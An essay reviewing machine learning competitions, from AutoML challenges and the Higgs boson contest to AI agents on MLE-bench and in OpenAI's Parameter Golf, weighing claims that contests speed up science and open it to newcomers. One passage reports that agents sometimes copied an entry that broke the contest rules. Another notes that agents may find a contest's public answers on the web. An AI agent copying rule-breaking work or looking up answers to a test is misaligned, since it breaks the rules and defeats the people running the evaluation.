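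Neural architecture search, in which software designs the neural network, was a popular research topic at the time but too slow to use. The organisers reran a dozen of the leading programs and their combinations on six datasets, with a limit of two hours instead of 20 minutes. Accuracy changed by more than 0.05 in only 13 of 72 cases, which the organisers took as support for the 20-minute limit. However, the entrants had designed these programs for a short contest, so the experiment doesn't show what a program built for two hours could have done.

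The winning programs coped well with new datasets. Eight teams' average rankings on the five practice datasets had a correlation of 0.91 with their average rankings on the ten final ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. But all of the top nine programs contained hard-coded rules for particular kinds of data, such as images or text, and would probably fail on an unfamiliar kind.

The organisers had encouraged this design too. Their strongest baseline identified the type of data from its shape and then, for most types, ran a leading program from an earlier contest. Many teams started from that baseline. For later contests, the organisers planned to encode the data so that programs could not easily recognise its type.

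### From AutoML to AI agents

Hutter's group has since applied pre-training to tables with TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. It can make predictions for a new, fairly small table within seconds, without searching through models.

The larger change is that language models can now write the whole program, whereas Auto-sklearn could only choose from options that people had written. An agent, a language model that can run code and act on the results, reads the task description, prepares the data, trains models and revises its work.

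Researchers often test such agents on old contests. The best-known test, OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024), uses 75 past Kaggle competitions and counts how often an agent would have won a medal. The best system's medal rate rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026, according to Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*. In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* reported medals in 54 of the 75 competitions, counting the best of three runs.

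The winning solutions to old contests are often public, so an agent that searches the web may find the answer to the problem it is meant to solve. Jin and colleagues note that the MLE-bench leaderboard has stopped accepting new entries, partly over such concerns. They built a stricter test in which agents could learn only from contests that the target contest could not have influenced. Lessons from those contests still more than doubled an agent's average score. This approach resembles auto-sklearn's first step, but with written advice in place of a list of settings.

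Agents do not always beat the older tools. *AgentGA* (2026) compares an agent with AutoGluon, a classical AutoML program, on 16 Kaggle contests. On average, the agent beat 71% of human entrants and AutoGluon beat 58%, but AutoGluon did better than the agent in five of the contests. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Ferreira and colleagues in which agents tuned a model by editing its training code and came close to matching classical hyperparameter search, but did not match it. Agents seem to have an advantage when they can change the whole approach, while numerical search is still a good way to set hyperparameters.

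Agents also repeat some old mistakes. In *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, Clark gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 Codex, which their makers have since replaced, 24 hours on each of three contests. They finished around the 90th percentile on images and tables, but only at the 13th and 51st on recordings of children's speech. They often chose an overfitted version over their best one, and rarely began a training run longer than 15 minutes. On the image task, Claude planned five-fold cross-validation but used a single split.

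People now routinely enter live contests with agents. A human expert directing three language models won a Kaggle contest on tabular data in March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*. They built 850 models and combined 150 of them, using the ensemble strategy of 2015 on a much larger scale.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an eight-week contest to train the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes. The contest had more than 1,000 participants, and the vast majority of those who submitted entries said they had used AI agents. When an entry that broke the rules scored well, other people's agents sometimes copied it. Hundreds of entries arrived on some days, so OpenAI built an AI tool to pick out those that needed human review.

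An agent called Aiden set seven of the contest's 47 records, more than twice as many as the most successful human, who set three. Jiang (2026), whose company built Aiden, says in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that almost all the ideas behind Aiden's records came from people, through published papers or other entrants' work. Aiden's strength was persistence. It ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days and found combinations that others had missed.

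Companies are using similar agents on their own products. *MLE Agents* (Raj, 2026) describes a system that improves the ranking of search results. In one campaign, it completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 of the changes, including several designs that the engineers had never tried. The best model increased searches by 0.23% in a large trial with real users. Engineers still set the objective, guided the search for better models and reviewed the final one. Scores on stored data did not always predict how users would respond, so deciding what to optimise remained difficult. In the AutoML challenges, the organisers had done this themselves by preparing every dataset and choosing how to score it.

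## Do competitions speed up science and open it to newcomers?

### Guyon's case

Guyon claims that competitions speed up research and let more people take part in it. Each claim combines several smaller ones, which need different evidence.

The simplest argument that competitions speed up science is that they get many researchers working on one question at once. In *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, a book Guyon co-edited, Albrecht, Andreoletti and colleagues (2025) point to CASP, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, held every two years since 1994. The AI system AlphaFold demonstrated unprecedented accuracy at CASP.

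Contests should also compare methods more fairly than papers do. Researchers writing a paper have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013) points out that contestants use whatever method they think will win, whoever invented it, and that the organisers score them on new data.

At the start of her 2023 tutorial, Guyon quotes the statistician David Donoho, who thinks some fields are approaching "frictionless reproducibility", where researchers anywhere can build on each other's work almost immediately. This requires shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. Guyon lists the obstacles as private code, private or biased data, the cost of experiments, restricted access to trained models, leaderboard overfitting and unreported negative results. A contest gives everyone the same data, but it doesn't make computing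 cheaper or guarantee shared code.

Guyon argues that free platforms and starting kits let outsiders in. In the conference keynote *NeurIPS Competitions* (2022), Guyon and Viegas called for more diverse organisers and participants, and for problems that matter to local as well as global communities. In her *Acceptance speech* (2021) for a BBVA Foundation award, Guyon said she wanted to put AI "in the hands of the many" so that "the powerful few" could not misuse it, and presented her AutoML contests as a way to reduce the expertise people need.

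### The Higgs boson challenge

Most of these claims can be checked against a contest that Guyon helped organise in 2014 with physicists from ATLAS, one of the two experiments at CERN that had discovered the Higgs boson two years earlier. Entrants had to pick out the rare particle collisions in which a Higgs boson decayed into two tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron. They received 250,000 simulated collisions with the answers and another 550,000 without, each described by 30 numbers.

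The score estimated how convincing a discovery would be, in standard deviations:

AMS = √(2[(s + b + 10) ln(1 + s/(b + 10)) − s])

In the formula, s is the number of real Higgs events that a program would select in a year's data, and b is the number of other events, called background, that it would select by mistake. The result is close to s/√b, the signal divided by the typical random variation in the background. A program that selects 200 Higgs events and 3,000 background events scores about 3.6. The 10 stops anyone from winning with a tiny selection that happens to contain almost no background.

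According to *Higgs Machine Learning Challenge* (Rousseau, 2015), a review by one of the organisers, 1,785 teams took part, a record for Kaggle at the time. Gábor Melis, a Hungarian graduate in software engineering and mathematics, won with a score of 3.81. According to ATLAS's *Machine Learning Wins the Higgs Challenge* (2014), he combined many neural networks and used no knowledge of physics. Melis had expected a physicist with machine learning skills to win.

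This result supports the claim that contests let outsiders in, but the physicists had already done much of the work. Many of the 30 numbers were quantities they had designed to separate Higgs events from the rest. Rousseau reports that scores fell below 3 when people removed these quantities.

Physicists took up the method of a team that finished 45th. Tianqi Chen, a doctoral student in Seattle, released a fast program called XGBoost early in the contest and helped other entrants use it. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, as Intel's program did in the AutoML challenge. The organisers gave Chen's team a special award for combining good performance with simplicity. ATLAS physicists used XGBoost in *Observation of Higgs boson production in association with a top quark pair* (2018). *Boosting Sensitivity to HH→bb̄γγ with Graph Neural Networks and XGBoost* (2025) describes XGBoost as widely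 adopted in the field.

Chen wrote XGBoost because his earlier research code was too slow, not because of the contest. The contest gave him a large group of users, whose feedback improved the program, and brought it to the attention of physicists. That probably saved the physicists time, though nobody knows how much.

Physicists did not quickly adopt the winner's neural networks. The best entry built on decision trees scored only 0.02 lower, and Melis told the organisers that neural networks weren't worth the extra tuning. Rousseau concluded that decision trees should remain the default, and admitted that physicists "sort of knew" this already. Deep learning has since become prominent in particle physics, as it has almost everywhere, so it is hard to say how much the contest contributed.

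The four months of competition were only part of the project. Rousseau's timeline lists 18 months for turning the physics problem into a contest and months or years, marked with a question mark, for bringing the solutions back to physics.

The organisers later released all 818,238 events. Students and researchers have used them in courses, theses and papers, and one later analysis matched Melis's score with much faster training. This is the kind of reuse Donoho has in mind. The reuse also went wrong in ways that a contest would have prevented. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, describe people who reported extremely good results after training programs on the events' statistical weights, which almost give away the answers. Because the organisers had held back no data, nobody could independently check for overfitting.

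### Scoring the uncertainty

The 2014 contest left out systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated detector that shifts every measurement in the same direction. Collecting more data does not remove such errors. The FAIR Universe challenge, a 2024 NeurIPS competition, made handling them the main task.

Benato, Bhimji and colleagues (2024), in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition*, describe a dataset of 280 million simulated collisions, which took 1.8 million processor-hours to make. Entrants had to estimate how many Higgs events a sample contained, relative to the number that theory predicts, while six possible errors distorted the data by unknown amounts. They gave a range that should contain the true value 68.27% of the time, the usual one-standard-deviation interval. The score was

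score = −ln[(w + 0.01) × f(c)]

where w is the average width of the ranges and c is the share that contained the truth. Narrow ranges score well, but only if they are honest. The penalty f equals 1 when c is close to 68.27% and rises steeply on either side.

Over 100 simulated experiments, for example, a program receives no penalty if its ranges contain the truth between 59 and 77 times. If they contain it only 50 times, the penalty factor f is about 15, which is as bad as making every range 15 times wider. If they contain it 87 times, a similar miss on the high side, f is about 9. The organisers penalised overconfidence more heavily because particle physicists consider it the worse fault.

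A team from Vienna's Institute of High Energy Physics led the public leaderboard with 0.878, ahead of Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois with 0.823. Elsharkawy led by 0.006 on the larger final test. Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* that the organisers could not reliably rank the two and declared a tie. Both winners wrote up their methods in full and released their code, unlike the winner of the gesture contests.

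The organisers found that programs could cut off their ranges at 3 because the true value never exceeded it, a trick that would be useless in a laboratory. A larger limitation is that entrants knew which six errors to expect, whereas real experiments also suffer from errors that nobody has thought of.

### Overfitting and unstable rankings

Critics of contests worry about leaderboard overfitting. In a clear case from the 2014 Higgs contest, Luboš Motl's team led the public ranking after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score there, then came eighth on the hidden data.

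Such cases seem to be uncommon. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results across many Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of whom work for Kaggle, wrote in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that this deeply surprised them. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies a related problem, overfitting by software that tries many settings on the same held-back data. It reports none in about 60% of runs and some in the rest.

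In *Challenge design roadmap* (2024), Escalante, Guyon and colleagues credit the single final submission on fresh data. Organisers can also release less information through the leaderboard, as in *The Ladder* (2015), where a team's new entry registers only if it clearly beats that team's previous best.

Fresh data may not be enough, however, if they resemble the old data too closely. In FAIR Universe's next contest, on weak gravitational lensing, entrants had to estimate how much matter the universe contains and how strongly it clumps. The training maps and the maps behind the public leaderboard came from the same 101 simulated universes. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two final tests, one on new maps of those universes and one on maps of ten others. Cmbagent, a team that used AI agents, won the first test but was not in the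 top six on the second. Shubhojit Naskar came third on the first test and won both the second test and the combined ranking.

Dai and colleagues accept that they could have warned entrants about the overlap, and have since made a test set from 82 new universes. Comparing public and final scores, as Roelofs and colleagues did, can easily miss this problem because both datasets may share the same limits.

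Data can also contain accidental clues. Sculley and colleagues report that the organisers of a Kaggle contest on detecting alien signals had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so entrants could read the answers from the timestamps.

The rankings may also be unreliable. In *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), Lena Maier-Hein and colleagues examined medical imaging contests and warned that rankings often depended on the choice of test data, the ranking method and who labelled the images. Organisers can reduce the effect of chance by using enough test examples, as Guyon's rule of thumb requires, and can measure it by randomly resampling the results thousands of times to see how often the order changes. In the 2014 Higgs contest, resampling showed that Melis's win was secure but that second and third place could have swapped.

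More data won't show which score is right. Auto-sklearn's lead, for example, depended partly on the AutoML challenge's scoring rules. Entrants also build their programs around the score. In a survey of medical imaging contests held in 2021, 71% of the entrants surveyed had designed their method with the metric in mind. A different metric would therefore have changed the programs as well as their ranking.

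### Scores without explanations

In the 2018 paper *Winner's Curse?*, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that machine learning researchers had become better at setting records than at explaining them. Contests can make this worse. In a proposal reprinted by Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, Frank Hutter, whose team won the AutoML challenges, says that the team with the most people and engineering drive often wins, and that it is often unclear why. Rousseau had the same difficulty with the Higgs contest, where each entrant had combined many ideas by trial and error and the organisers struggled to tell which had helped.

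ChaLearn responds by collecting fact sheets and winners' code, then running ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a program at a time and measure the effect. This helps, but Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023) note in *Why is the winner the best?* that ablations cover only a few features of the submitted program. Ablations also don't show how the team arrived at it. Eisenmann and colleagues instead surveyed people in 80 medical imaging contests and linked their answers to their rankings. The habits that stood out among highly ranked teams were designing for the metric and studying the cases their program got wrong.

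Hutter would limit each contest to one task, such as tuning hyperparameters or preparing data, and keep everything else fixed, so that researchers could tell what caused a better score. This seems the strongest answer to the 2018 criticism, although entrants would have less freedom to try something unexpected.

Sculley has since become a defender of competitions. The 2025 paper argues that fixed benchmarks no longer work for language models, which may have seen the questions during training. In a contest, thousands of teams can face a new task at the same time, sometimes before the answers exist. In one Kaggle contest, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published laboratory results.

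This is a good argument that contest scores can be trustworthy, but it does little to explain them. For that, Sculley and colleagues rely on entrants' forum posts and shared code, and on studies that compare many contests. They say such studies are extremely rare in AI. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) have begun this work in *Kaggle Chronicles*, using 15 years of Kaggle's code and discussions. Kaggle has a commercial interest in the argument, and Guyon sits on its research advisory board.

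The 2025 paper also conflicts with part of Guyon's case. It treats a test as spoiled once anyone has shared it online, and says robustness should come before reproducibility when the two clash. Donoho's approach, however, depends on sharing data. Organisers can reconcile these positions by publishing old test sets and making new ones, which somebody has to pay for.

### Do contest results matter outside the contest?

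Kiri Wagstaff complained in 2012 that machine learning researchers chased scores on standard datasets without asking whether the improvements mattered to anyone else. In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues objected to treating a few benchmarks as measures of general ability, since no single dataset can represent everything. Both wrote mainly about benchmarks, but their objections also apply to contests. ChaLearn's job-interview contest, for example, rewarded programs for agreeing with strangers' first impressions, not for finding good employees.

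The Higgs organisers deliberately simplified the data by leaving out systematic errors, some kinds of background and many corrections, so that nobody could use it for actual physics. This let outsiders compete but made the results less useful to physicists. FAIR Universe restored part of the difficulty ten years later.

Some results do hold outside the contest. In OpenVaccine, a Kaggle contest on predicting how quickly the RNA in vaccines breaks down, entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks. Sculley and colleagues report that the programs also worked on much longer RNA molecules than those in the contest. Results were less clear in the medical imaging contests of 2021. The organisers who replied to Eisenmann and colleagues said that 43% of winning programs beat the state of the art, but that only 11% of the contests had solved the underlying problem. These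 organisers may have judged their own contests too favourably.

None of this proves that contests speed up science. No controlled comparison, such as running contests on only some of a set of similar problems, shows what would have happened without them. One of the best-known successes is the ImageNet contest, where deep learning made its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Escalante and Kruchinina, in *Academic Competitions*, call it a catalyst for the advances that followed, not their cause. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that contests quickly make a good method visible to people who would otherwise have ignored it.

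### Who enters and who wins

The best data on entrants come from the same medical imaging contests. *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) analysed 249 survey responses. The teams came from 34 countries, and 54% of respondents had never entered a machine learning contest before. Doctoral students were the largest group, at 34%, and another 19% were master's students. Only 16% said prize money mattered to them.

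These contests were therefore open to beginners, but mostly to those at universities. Some 86% of respondents worked or studied at an academic institution, and only 4% had no institution. The survey covered only people who submitted a final entry, but in the Higgs contest, 6,517 people downloaded the data and only 1,942 submitted anything. The survey's profile of a typical entrant leaves out gender, so we can't tell from it whether contests bring more women into the field.

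Winners had more experience. The typical leader of a winning team had a doctorate in computer science, five years' experience in medical imaging and four in deep learning. Skill should count in a contest, so this is not unfair in itself, but the number of participants is a poor guide to who gets the recognition.

Computing power also matters, but only a quarter of respondents called their equipment a bottleneck. The median team used 267 hours of graphics processor time to develop its method, or about 11 days on a single chip. One team used 10,000 hours, or more than a year on a single chip.

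The organisers of the lensing contest kept the training data below 10 gigabytes so that more people could enter. The team that came second overall still used 200 processors for five hours to make 100,000 extra simulations. Naskar, from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, beat that team with a compact network trained on the supplied maps. One result doesn't prove that entrants compete on equal terms, but this one would have been unlikely without free data and a public ranking.

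Guyon's hope that automation will spread power more widely is harder to support. Auto-sklearn is free and chooses models for its users, but they still need data worth learning from. Easier software also doesn't lower the cost of experiments or open up access to trained models, two obstacles Guyon herself lists. Using the AI agents that now enter contests takes even less expertise, but the strongest agents run on models that a few companies control.
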